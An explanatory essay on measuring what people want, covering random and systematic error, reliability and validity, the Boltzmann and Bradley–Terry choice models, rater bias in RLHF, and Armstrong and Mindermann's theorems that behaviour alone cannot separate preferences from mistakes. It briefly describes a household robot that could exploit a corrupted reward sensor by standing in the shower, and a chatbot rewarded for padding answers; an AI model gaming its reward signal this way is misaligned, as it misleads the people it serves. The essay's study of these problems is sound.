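# Measuring What People Want: Random and Systematic Error in Evidence from Behaviour, Speech and the Brain

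## What it means to measure a preference

A person has a preference when they want one thing more than another. Nobody can observe a preference directly, so shops, pollsters, economists, neuroscientists and the builders of AI systems work from signals such as purchases, survey answers, ratings and recordings of brain activity. Measuring a preference means using these signals to estimate what the person wants, or their underlying preference. The estimate will usually contain two kinds of error. Random error varies from one measurement to the next and averages zero. Systematic error, or measurement bias, shifts measurements in one direction, and repeating them does not remove it. AI systems meant to serve people learn from enormous numbers of clicks, ratings and comparisons, but more data reduces only the random error.

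Suppose a woman who is trying to lose weight buys sweets most days. When her doctor asks, she says she wants to eat well. In a brain scanner, a region that neuroscientists associate with value responds equally strongly when she sees a chocolate bar and when she sees an apple.

She is invented, but people much like her have taken part in experiments. *Can we have a second helping?* (Scholz, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reports on 80 people in the Netherlands who were dieting and who enjoyed sweets and other junk food. Each lay in a scanner and rated 50 foods for healthiness and for taste, then chose between eating each food and eating a neutral reference food. They knew that one of their choices would be served afterwards. Sixty-five failed to exercise self-control in most of the trials that called for it. They accepted 73 per cent of the foods they had rated tasty and unhealthy, while the other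 15 accepted 19 per cent. Ignorance about which foods were healthy does not explain the gap, since the two groups' average health ratings correlated at 0.99.

The scans are harder to interpret. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, rose with how much people wanted to eat a food. It tracked both taste and health among the 15 who mostly resisted, but only taste among the 65. *BOLD activity during emotion reappraisal positively correlates with dietary self-control success* reports that overlapping brain regions respond to the tastiness and healthiness of foods. So the woman's brain could respond equally strongly to the chocolate and the apple for different reasons, and the strength of those responses would not show which food she would rather have in her diet.

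### Choice, statement, enjoyment and reflection

Before deciding which of her signals is wrong, we have to say what they are supposed to indicate. "What she wants" can mean at least four things.

Her purchases are evidence of a revealed preference, which is one inferred from what someone chooses. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) accept that choices often show what people prefer, as when a ten-year-old picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. Their counter-example is a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares. Workers in one survey rated their employer's shares as less risky, on average, than a diversified fund, so the choice probably reflects confusion about risk as well as any liking for the company.

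What the woman tells her doctor is evidence of a stated preference. Economists have mostly distrusted stated preferences because purchases have consequences that statements lack. Yet in figures that Beshears and colleagues cite, 70 per cent of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41 per cent had stopped for at least a day in the previous year in a failed attempt to quit. These attempts make it hard to dismiss what the smokers said as idle talk.

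Neither the purchases nor the statement settles whether she enjoys the sweets. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish decision utility, the weight an outcome carries in a choice, from experienced utility, the pleasure or pain of the outcome itself. They imagine a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Every morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters, and his choices do not reflect the pain. Addiction may make the two utilities diverge even in people whose memory is sound. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, argue that drugs can sensitise the brain's dopamine system in vulnerable people, who then want the drug more without liking it more.

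Anyone measuring enjoyment also has to choose between pleasure at the time and pleasure in memory. In one hospital study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, patients reported their discomfort every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy and judged the whole procedure later. The procedures varied widely in length, but length barely correlated with the later judgement (0.03). The average of the discomfort at the worst moment and in the last moments predicted that judgement well (0.67).

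Her reflective preference is what she would want if she had adequate information and had thought about it enough. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can differ from what people choose, using an imaginary "smart pantry" that records what its owner eats and restocks to match. The owner knows she will finish any crisps in the house, so she has been buying only small bags. The pantry records that the crisps always get eaten, so it orders bigger and bigger bags. Its forecasts of what she will eat are excellent, but she ends up eating far more crisps than she would like.

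A person's reflective preferences are what she would want if she were rational and informed. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that to align an AI system with these preferences, someone has to apply a corrective filter to the preferences people actually show, so the method is no longer strictly empirical. Even a well-informed and clear-thinking person can want something that harms her, so reflective preference is not the same as well-being.

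What counts as an error depends on which of these targets we choose. The woman's purchases are an almost perfect measurement for a shop that wants to predict sales, but a poor one for her doctor, who wants to know how she would like to eat. Any premise about what is a mistake and what is a preference is a normative assumption, which we cannot get from observation. Choosing a target is also not enough to identify a preference, because behaviour alone is compatible with many different underlying preferences.

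### The measurement model

Once somebody has chosen a target, a simple equation describes any one measurement:

observation = underlying preference + systematic error + random error

Suppose we want to measure the woman's reflective preference, and her reflective wish for sweets is 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. An app estimates it from her shopping. The shop puts sweets beside the till, which raises the estimates by 20 points on average, and day-to-day changes in mood and hunger scatter them around their average with a standard deviation of 30. If those changes are independent, averaging the estimates over *n* days divides their spread by the square root of *n* but leaves the 20-point error unchanged.

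| Days averaged | Systematic error | Spread of the random error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 36.1 |
| 9 | 20 | 10 | 22.4 |
| 100 | 20 | 3 | 20.2 |
| 900 | 20 | 1 | 20.0 |

The typical total error is the square root of the sum of the squared random and systematic errors. The first nine days of data reduce it substantially, while the last 800 barely reduce it but make the analyst more confident. After 900 days, an analyst who looks only at the scatter will report about 60, give or take 2, when the answer is 40.

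The first term of the equation stands for a settled preference, which we assume people have. That seems reasonable for sweets, but on unfamiliar or abstract questions people may have no view until someone asks.

Psychologists have used a shorter version for most of a century. In classical test theory, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets it out, an observed score is a true score plus error, X = T + E. *Measurement Symmetry and Heisenberg Geometry* (2026) gives the standard definition of the true score as the expected value of the observed score, which is the value the average would converge on if the measurement were repeated endlessly. For the woman and her app, that value is 60. The word "true" is misleading here because the true score includes the systematic error, and E contains only the random error.

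### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Classical test theory makes it a ratio: the variance of true scores across people, divided by the variance of observed scores. Say the app has many users, whose true scores differ with a standard deviation of 15. The true variance is 225, the random variance on a single day is 900, and reliability is 225/1125, or 0.20. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the gain from averaging *k* equivalent measurements:

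reliability of the average = k × reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × reliability)

Nine days therefore bring the app from 0.20 to 0.69, which is a large improvement.

Adding 20 points of bias to every user's score does not change reliability, because a constant does not change the variance. If the bias differs from user to user but stays fixed for each (some people are more easily tempted by a display at the till), reliability normally goes up. If these personal biases have a variance of 100 and are unrelated to the other parts of the score, single-day reliability rises from 0.20 to 0.27, and the increase comes entirely from stable error.

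A measurement is valid if it captures what it is meant to capture. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) follows the usual convention of assigning random errors to reliability and systematic errors to validity. An example from AI training shows how a measure can be reliable without being valid. Companies that build chatbots pay people, called raters, to score or compare the chatbots' answers, and may ask them which answer is more helpful. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes one rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". The first rater may give the same verdicts next month and pass every test of consistency, which would make the verdicts reliable. They would still be invalid if the company wanted to know which answers support people in distress.

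Such a case also shows that whether an error is random or systematic depends on what one repeats. However many questions one rater answers, the error from that rater's personal reading of "helpful" will not shrink. Asking other raters might remove it, but only if their readings scatter evenly around the intended one, which they often may not. Generalisability theory, an extension of classical test theory that *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also describes, splits the single error term into one part that shrinks with the number of questions, another that shrinks with the number of raters, and a third that shrinks with the product of the two.

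Checking validity is awkward because nobody has the right answer to hand. Researchers usually compare two measures that ought to capture the same thing and see whether people who score high on one score high on the other. Random error alone will make the agreement look worse than it is. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

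Here *r* is the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The formula can be used to check whether noise alone could explain a conflict between two signals, and there are good data for doing this with risk preferences. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled 358 measures of people's appetite for risk, taken from more than 579,000 respondents. Self-ratings ("are you generally willing to take risks?") had an average reliability of 0.61, while behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries, averaged 0.25. The square root of 0.61 × 0.25 is 0.39, so self-ratings and tasks would correlate at only 0.39 even if they measured exactly the same trait.

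The observed correlations between different kinds of measure were around 0.1 or lower. Using the formula to correct 0.1 for unreliability gives a true correlation of about 0.26, far below 1. This estimate is rough because it treats averages over many measures as if they came from a single pair. But Bagaïni and colleagues reached the same conclusion another way, finding that differences in reliability accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in how well measures agreed. What people say about risk and what they do in a lottery task seem to be largely different things, and repeating either measure more often would not make them agree closely. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability of three uncertainty preference measures* used repeated sessions with a narrower set of tasks. Averaging the sessions improved agreement, but most of the correlations stayed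 below 0.5.

Low reliability also limits how strongly brain recordings can correlate with other measures. *Test–retest reliability of approach-avoidance conflict decision-making during functional magnetic resonance imaging* cites a meta-analysis by Elliott and colleagues in which the average reliability of brain activity measured during tasks was 0.397. If a scan with that reliability were compared with a self-rating with a reliability of 0.61, the highest correlation we could expect would be 0.49.

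Spearman's correction can be unreliable when measures are noisy. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, the true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1. The formula is safer for working out how far noise could lower a correlation than for recovering the exact true value.

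### The Boltzmann model

Choices do not arrive as points on a scale, so a researcher who wants to learn from them needs a rule linking how much a person wants things to what she picks. Write *r* for her reward function, which gives each option a number for how much she wants it. According to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the most common rule in machine learning is the Boltzmann model, which borrows its form from statistical physics. It makes the probability of a choice proportional to the exponential of its expected reward times a parameter β (beta). With two options this becomes

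P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Beta (β) stands for how consistently she picks the better option. Suppose the chocolate bar is worth 2 to her and the neutral reference food is worth 1. If β is 0, she picks each half the time. She takes the chocolate 73 per cent of the time if β is 1, and 95 per cent if β is 3. Keeping β at 1 and widening the gap in reward to 3 also gives 95 per cent. The probability depends only on β times the gap, so we cannot tell from these choices whether she has a mild preference and chooses consistently or has a strong preference and chooses erratically.

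The 65 Dutch dieters accepted tasty, unhealthy food 73 per cent of the time. Suppose a single dieter had chosen chocolate at that rate, though on reflection she would rather have had the reference food. A researcher fits the model with β at 1. The model cannot represent her preference, because for any β above 0 the option with the higher reward is chosen more than half the time. The fit therefore puts the chocolate one unit above the reference food and treats the 27 choices in 100 in which she resisted as random slips. With 100 choices, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.23. With 10,000, the standard error falls to about 0.02, but the estimate still puts the chocolate above the reference food.

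The model treats every departure from the better option as random. This fairly describes someone grabbing one of two similar yoghurts in a hurry, and the model has respectable defences, including that it can describe a person for whom working out the best choice takes effort. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that human departures from the best choice are often systematic. People respond to how a question frames the options, weigh losses more heavily than gains, and misjudge very high and very low probabilities. A single β cannot capture these patterns because they are not random noise around the better option.

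The same formula, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model when the data are comparisons, is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a program that scores any answer, adjusting it until the formula, applied to its scores, makes the raters' picks as probable as possible. Finally, they train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that this procedure assumes that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining raters who disagree recovers the true signal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists some common flaws in the data, including that longer answers look more helpful and that raters may prefer a fluent wrong answer. Suppose raters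 choose the longer of two equally good answers 60 per cent of the time. With β at 1, the reward model learns to score the longer one 0.41 points higher. Collecting more comparisons makes that estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias, so training rewards the chatbot for padding its answers to every user.

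## Why behaviour alone cannot settle what someone wants

The AI researcher Paul Christiano asks whether we could work out what a person wants from a list of everything she would do in every situation she could meet. He calls this the easy goal inference problem because it removes all the practical obstacles, allowing unlimited computing power and accepting an approximate answer. He still considered the problem wide open.

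For the woman who buys sweets, the table would include her purchases, what she tells her doctor, what she would say an hour after finishing a chocolate bar, and what she would buy after a month of reading about nutrition. We could learn nothing more by questioning her, because her answers would already be in the table. There would also be no random error left to average away. But the table would not show which of her actions were mistakes.

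A program with this table could predict her perfectly. Christiano points out that perfect accuracy here takes us "exactly to human mimicry and no farther", although in most of machine learning a more accurate model is a better one. An assistant built on the program would buy sweets whenever she would have bought them. To do better than she does, it would have to distinguish the behaviour it should copy from the behaviour it should correct. Accuracy cannot help with this, because one program might class the sweets as lapses and another might class what she tells her doctor as politeness, yet both would predict the same purchases and conversations.

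Economists similarly distinguish "reduced-form" models, which summarise behaviour, from "structural" models, which infer preferences (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Both can make predictions, but economists need structural models to assess whether a new policy would leave people better off.

A crude account of people's mistakes may be good enough for tasks people already do well, such as driving, which is Christiano's example. Rawat and Rust describe work at Google Maps that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and used them to recommend routes, improving route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Christiano doubts that the same approach would work for designing a city or running a company, where the consequences of a decision reach far beyond any simple domain.

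### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this worry into mathematics. They describe a person in two parts. Her reward function *R* gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. Her planner *p* turns the reward function into behaviour, and it contains all her skills, habits and biases. If π stands for her behaviour, meaning the complete table of what she does in each situation, then

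p(R) = π

We know π exactly, and we know how the world responds to her actions. We want to recover *p* and *R*, which is like trying to find two numbers when we know only that they add up to ten.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the given behaviour. So the table is consistent with the woman wanting nothing in life except to own as many umbrellas as possible, and being so bad at pursuing this that she buys sweets instead.

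Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Adding the same constant to every reward, or doubling them all, does not change which option is best, so we rarely need to tell such reward functions apart. Others arise because we have seen a person in too few situations, and we can remove them by watching her in more. The ambiguity between planner and reward function remains even when we have seen how she acts in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann regard it as a case of David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

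The problem also arises in RLHF. According to *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), developers cannot learn both what raters value and how raters choose without a further assumption, such as the Boltzmann model.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the harm of a wrong guess by regret, the gap between the reward a person gets and the most she could have got. For example, an assistant might have to serve tea or coffee to someone whose tastes are unknown. If it always serves the same drink, that drink could be worth −1 to her and the other 1, a regret of 2. Tossing a coin is the safest policy, but its expected regret is still 1 if she loves one drink and hates the other, so no policy can guarantee an expected regret below half the maximum.

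Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a general version of this for agents whose evidence about rewards may be corrupt. They imagine a household robot whose reward sensor gives the highest possible reading whenever it stands in the shower. The robot cannot tell whether being in the shower is really that rewarding or the sensor is broken, and a high reading for baking cakes would be just as ambiguous. Whatever the robot does, some possible reward function gives it at least half the worst possible regret. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the theorem to people by treating human behaviour as corrupt evidence of what people want.

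The theorem assumes that every reward function and every way of corrupting the evidence is possible. It also concerns the worst case, so we cannot use it to estimate how much an assistant is likely to lose without assuming that some reward functions are more probable than others.

### Degenerate explanations of a coffee habit

A man orders coffee every morning and evening, and he sleeps badly. Most of us would say that he wants coffee in the morning but would prefer tea in the evening, when he orders coffee out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann show that three much stranger explanations, which they call degenerate, fit this behaviour and any other.

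One explanation has an indifferent planner, which outputs the man's behaviour whatever the rewards are, so every reward can be zero. Another has a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the man does and 0 to everything else. The last has an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and a reward function that gives −1 to whatever he does and 0 to everything else. We can also reverse any explanation, including the sensible one, by changing the sign of every reward and using a planner that changes the signs back before choosing actions.

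| Explanation | Morning rewards (coffee, tea) | Evening rewards (coffee, tea) | How he chooses | What we should serve him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Best drink in the morning, same again in the evening | Coffee, then tea |
| Sensible, reversed | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Worst drink in the morning, same again in the evening | Tea, then coffee |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Coffee twice, whatever the rewards | Anything |
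| Greedy | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Best drink each time | Coffee, then coffee |
| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Worst drink each time | Tea, then tea |

All five explanations predict that he will order coffee twice a day, but they lead to different recommendations about what he should drink, which together cover every possible combination of drinks. Watching him for another ten years would not help us choose between the explanations. Hearing him say that he wishes he had ordered tea would not help either, because on the greedy explanation, saying so is just another thing he does because it is rewarding.

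Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which the reversed explanation is plausible too, unlike in the coffee case. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely holding could beat, but Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident betting that he will. For this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. We might be able to tell which she wants by examining the procedure in her head, if we could see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But we would first have to know which parts of the procedure represented the cards and which represented Bob.

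### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Occam's razor is the principle that, other things being equal, we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. It is usually enough to overcome results like Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, and it seems like it should rule out a secret passion for umbrellas. To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by their Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair.

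The degenerate explanations are very simple by this measure. The shortest program for any pair that fits the man's behaviour can be used to generate that behaviour, by applying the pair's planner to its reward function. One short extra instruction, such as "ignore the rewards and do this", then gives the indifferent explanation. Another, such as "score 1 for doing this and 0 for anything else, and pick the highest score", gives the greedy one. So no explanation can be more than a few such instructions shorter than the degenerate ones. Reversing an explanation adds only a couple of minus signs to its program.

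How much these steps add to the length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c*-reasonable if no step adds more than *c*. For any such language, they prove that the three degenerate pairs are at most *c* longer than the shortest pair that fits, and that the lengths of any pair and its reverse differ by at most *c*. They do not prove that the languages we ought to use have a small *c*, which is a matter of judgement. Somebody could design a language in which the single character 0 stood for the sensible explanation and every other explanation took millions of characters. Occam's razor would then select the sensible explanation, but the designer would have needed to know that explanation in advance.

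Their remaining claim, an informal conjecture they have not proved, is that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. The difference in length matters because, under the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. Suppose the sensible explanation were the shortest, and reversing it added three bits. The reversed version would be one eighth as probable, and further observation would not change that, since both make the same predictions. An assistant might reasonably act on odds of eight to one. But if the sensible explanation is hundreds of bits longer than the greedy one, a preference for simplicity will all but rule it out.

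Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture by arguing that a sensible explanation has to contain a lot of detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, an effect called anchoring. A full account of a person would have to specify how strongly anchoring affects her, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The greedy explanation needs none of this because it assumes she makes no mistakes. They also note that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

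These arguments show that the sensible explanation is long, but it could still be the shortest one available, because human behaviour is complicated and any program that reproduces it will be long. If people really do pursue goals imperfectly, the most compact description of what they do might well mention those goals. Christiano gives a reason to doubt this. He describes human decisions as the product of a tangle of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. A compact description of those processes might not divide into wants and mistakes at all, and if it did, the "want" would most likely be reproductive success. Even if we found the simplest explanation, we could therefore infer the wrong goal from it. The conjecture seems likely to be true, but the case for it is much weaker than the case for the theorems.

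Other measures of simplicity do not obviously do better. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the indifferent explanation remains among the simplest even if we count a program's running time as well as its length. Limiting the complexity of only the reward function or only the planner does not help either, because in each degenerate explanation one of the two is trivial. Even if we required them to be about equally complex, a mixed explanation, indifferent in some situations and greedy in others, could probably meet that requirement.

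### How much an assumption of competence buys

Even if we assume that people plan rationally given their beliefs, as economists commonly do, many reward functions can still explain the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe this as a basic problem for their field. In the models they survey, choices depend on a person's rewards, beliefs about what each action will lead to, and how heavily the person discounts the future. A perfectly rational man might drink coffee at night because he enjoys it more than sleep, because he does not believe that it keeps him awake, or because he hardly cares about tomorrow. Telling him about caffeine could help if he is misinformed, but would only pester him if he simply loves coffee. Researchers often also assume that they know the discount rate.

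We could instead assume that people make mistakes at first but learn from them. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who is still discovering which films she likes. They assume that her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero, which makes her a "no-regret learner". We can then take her latest choice as her favourite. The total regret from following this rule is at most one unit more than the limit on her total regret.

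The *strength* of her preferences is harder to infer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any method of estimating it, there is a no-regret learner for whom the errors keep accumulating at a constant rate. This is because once she has settled on thrillers, her choices will look much the same whether she finds comedies almost as good or cannot stand them. Under the stronger assumption that she follows the Boltzmann model, with estimates of her own rewards that become accurate over time, an observer who knows β can recover the relative strengths from how often she picks each genre.

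### A user who misperceives outcomes

Some mistakes never fade, because they distort the experience from which people would have to learn. Suppose our coffee drinker tries two remedies for his insomnia. The first gives him a good night 20 per cent of the time and the second 60 per cent. In the morning he is a poor judge of how he slept. He recognises a good night as good with probability *u* = 0.9, but he also takes a bad night for a good one with probability *v* = 0.3. The rate at which each remedy seems to work is therefore

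perceived rate = u × true rate + v × (1 − true rate)

For the first remedy this is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.42, and for the second it is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.66.

Another man might judge his nights perfectly and have remedies that really do work 42 and 66 per cent of the time. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that nobody can tell these two men apart by watching which remedies they take. The proof assumes that both men begin with the same beliefs, update them correctly on what they perceive, and choose by Thompson sampling. Each evening, a man draws a plausible success rate for each remedy from his current beliefs and takes the remedy with the higher draw.

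The proof is by induction over nights. If the two men have perceived the same results so far, they hold the same beliefs and are equally likely to choose each remedy. Whichever remedy they choose, they are equally likely to perceive a good night. Every sequence of choices, of any length, therefore has the same probability for both men. So an observer who starts out thinking it 50 per cent likely that a man misperceives his sleep will still think so after a thousand nights. In simulations, the statistical classifiers that Biechy and colleagues trained to spot the biased user were right 50 per cent of the time, and a small language model, Qwen3-4B, did no better.

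In one respect this result is more troubling than Armstrong and Mindermann's, because it needs no bizarre hypotheses. Both men want to sleep well, and both reason correctly from what they perceive. The observer's one handicap is that he sees their choices but not the outcomes. In the simulations, an observer who could also see whether each choice had turned out well learned which users were biased. But a company often knows what its customers chose without knowing how much the choice helped them.

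With these numbers, both men come to favour the second remedy, and the observer only underestimates its advantage, at 24 points instead of 40. But the ranking reverses whenever *v* is greater than *u*. If *u* were 0.3 and *v* were 0.8, the perceived rates would be 0.70 and 0.50, and the man would come to favour the remedy that works less often. Biechy and colleagues included this combination of *u* and *v* in their tests, and the classifiers were again no better than chance.

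So far the man's misperception has been static, meaning that it does not depend on what he expects. Confirmation bias does depend on expectations, because the more confident someone is that a remedy works, the more likely he is to remember a bad night as a good one. Biechy and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on his initial beliefs, a person with strong confirmation bias has some chance of sticking with an inferior option for ever. In a simulation with four options, 1,824 of 4,000 biased users became stuck on one that worked half the time, although another worked 80 per cent of the time.

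An observer who is allowed to interfere can detect this bias by making the favoured option fail many times in a row. An accurate user notices and moves on, while a biased user who was already confident perceives successes, becomes more confident and stays. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite run of forced failures can tell the two apart with any desired accuracy, provided the user was confident enough to begin with. In one set of simulations, 16 forced failures gave 95 per cent accuracy, although the theorem guaranteed this only for 260. It took 27 rounds when the observer had to wait for the user to pick the option himself. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that even 16 failures in a row would drive most customers away, and they say that nobody should be allowed to fabricate outcomes for real users.

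The test can fail completely if the misperception is static. Suppose the man never mistakes a bad night for a good one (*v* = 0) but fails to notice 30 per cent of his good nights (*u* = 0.7). The remedies then seem to him to work 14 and 42 per cent of the time. He sees a forced failure as a failure, as would an accurate man whose remedies really worked at those rates. The two men react identically, so the observer cannot tell them apart. When *v* is above 0, the biased man will count some of the forced failures as good nights and the accurate man will not, so their behaviour can differ. Biechy and colleagues have not worked out which interventions would reliably identify the biased man, and they do not know whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening.

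Interventions do not solve the easy goal inference problem, because Christiano's table already includes how a person would respond to every intervention. Forced failures are informative here only because the model assumes what the user wants and how he learns. Without those assumptions, a man who keeps taking a remedy after 16 bad nights might be doing so because he likes the taste.

### The objection that people read each other all the time

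Every day we infer what other people want from their behaviour, though these results may seem to imply that we can't. People often agree with our inferences about them, and these inferences help us predict what they will do next. A friend who saw the man order coffee every evening and heard him complain every morning would probably know within a week what he wanted.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not deny this. Because the theorems apply to human observers as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must be relying on something besides observation. We share normative assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) suggests that much of this comes from empathy, as we project our own preferences and beliefs onto the person we are watching. If people's minds work alike, the friend's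 view of the man will tend to match his view of himself. Their agreement is then evidence that they share assumptions, but it does not show that the friend is right. Nor does successful prediction, because the greedy explanation predicts the man's orders just as well.

Armstrong goes further in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. He argues that a superintelligent AI with all the world's video feeds and perfect predictions of human behaviour could still conclude that people are fully rational, and that "It would not be wrong." The theorems do not establish that last claim. They show that behaviour could never reveal the AI's mistake, but it may still have made one. Someone who believes there are facts about what people want can accept all the mathematics and still say that the AI is wrong about the man and his coffee.

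The assumptions that people share about behaviour may not be fully reliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite work by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about lotteries. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side, so even one person's judgement of what is rational can depend on what she has just heard.

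It might be enough to give an AI system a small number of these assumptions. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, we label a few examples, telling the system that anchoring is a bias, or that people often fail to consider options they have never seen. The system uses these examples to form general concepts of preference, belief and bias. It could then make proper use of psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels, which would otherwise be only more human behaviour to predict.

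In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally very close to a matter of taste and has little in common with hindsight bias or racial bias. Moral feelings about purity seem to share some of the mechanisms of disgust. A system might therefore sort the labelled examples correctly but go wrong as soon as it moved beyond them. Greater intelligence would not fix this, because better reasoning would not supply the missing definition of what separates a preference from a bias. A large database of known lies and biases might not fix it either, since, as *Normative assumptions* points out, compiling one is just another way of asking people.

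Language models have since been trained on those psychology papers and can explain anchoring well. This favours the optimistic scenario for familiar biases that people agree on. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar or disputed cases, where we have no agreed answers to check a model against. Sammy Martin, replying to Armstrong, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of, which would require fewer labels. If the man always orders evening coffee but approves when someone brings him tea, the difference may be due to bias. We would still have to assume that his approval is closer to what he wants than his orders are.

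Another response is that we are asking for too much. The AI researcher Rohin Shah uses "ambitious value learning" to mean learning what people care about so completely that an AI system could optimise it and do better for them than they could themselves. His essay *What is ambitious value learning?* assumes unlimited data and computing power. Shah later became less optimistic about this project, and he doubts that we need to infer all human values perfectly and then optimise them as far as possible. He would prefer to build systems that start with an adequate understanding of what people want and learn more as they act.

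This makes the theorems much less of a problem in practice. The half-maximal bound applies to an agent that has ruled nothing out, whereas an assistant could start by assuming that people generally like to sleep, and could ask before changing anyone's order. If it guessed wrong, the man would then get only one unwanted cup of tea. But the assistant would still need normative assumptions to learn from his answers. If he says he wants his usual, it has to decide whether its guess was wrong or he is repeating a mistake.

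## How habits, temptation and ignorance distort inferences from choices

The Boltzmann model does not account for systematic mistakes, such as those caused by habit, temptation or false beliefs. A system that relies on it will interpret these mistakes as preferences.

### A temptation mistaken for a preference

Suppose the woman who buys sweets chooses every afternoon between a chocolate bar and an apple. On reflection she prefers the apple by 0.5 units of reward. When the chocolate is in front of her, temptation pulls her towards it with a strength of 1.89. The net pull towards chocolate is 1.89 − 0.5 = 1.39, so if β is 1 she takes the chocolate with probability

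1 / (1 + exp(−1.39)) = 0.80

A researcher who fits the Boltzmann model to these choices, with β at 1, infers from the 80 per cent that she prefers chocolate by 1.39. The model has a single term for what drives her, so the estimated preference includes the temptation. Watching her for more afternoons would make the researcher more confident in the estimate, but it would still have the wrong sign.

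Now suppose her canteen lets her order a week ahead. She feels no temptation at that distance, so her choice depends only on her preference, and she orders chocolate 1 / (1 + exp(0.5)) = 38 per cent of the time. The fitted model would have predicted 80 per cent. The researcher can measure the temptation by comparing the two results. Chocolate is 0.5 below the alternative a week ahead and 1.39 above it on the day, so temptation adds 1.89.

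But the subtraction gives the right answer only if her preference stayed the same all week. At least two other explanations fit both percentages exactly.

| Explanation | Preference for chocolate a week ahead | Preference for chocolate on the day | What else affects her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation | −0.5 | −0.5 | Temptation adds 1.89 on the day |
| Change of mind | −0.5 | 1.39 | Nothing |
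| Wishful ordering | 1.39 | 1.39 | Wanting to seem healthy takes off 1.89 a week ahead |

When someone plans to avoid chocolate and later chooses it, most of us would attribute the change to temptation. Other cases are less clear. Someone who orders soup for next Tuesday, and then wants a salad because the day turns out to be hot, has not given in to temptation. Both people chose one thing in advance and another when the time came, so the researcher needs a normative assumption about whether the earlier or the later choice reveals what the person wants.

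### Impatience that reverses plans

Psychologists and economists often explain such reversals by the way people discount the future. In hyperbolic discounting, a reward that is *d* days away gets the weight 1/(1 + *kd*), where *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so a person takes the $100. If we delay both payments by 30 days, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so she plans to wait for the $110. On the thirtieth day she changes her mind and takes the $100. Someone who discounts exponentially, multiplying the value of a reward by the same fraction for every day of delay, never reverses a plan like this.

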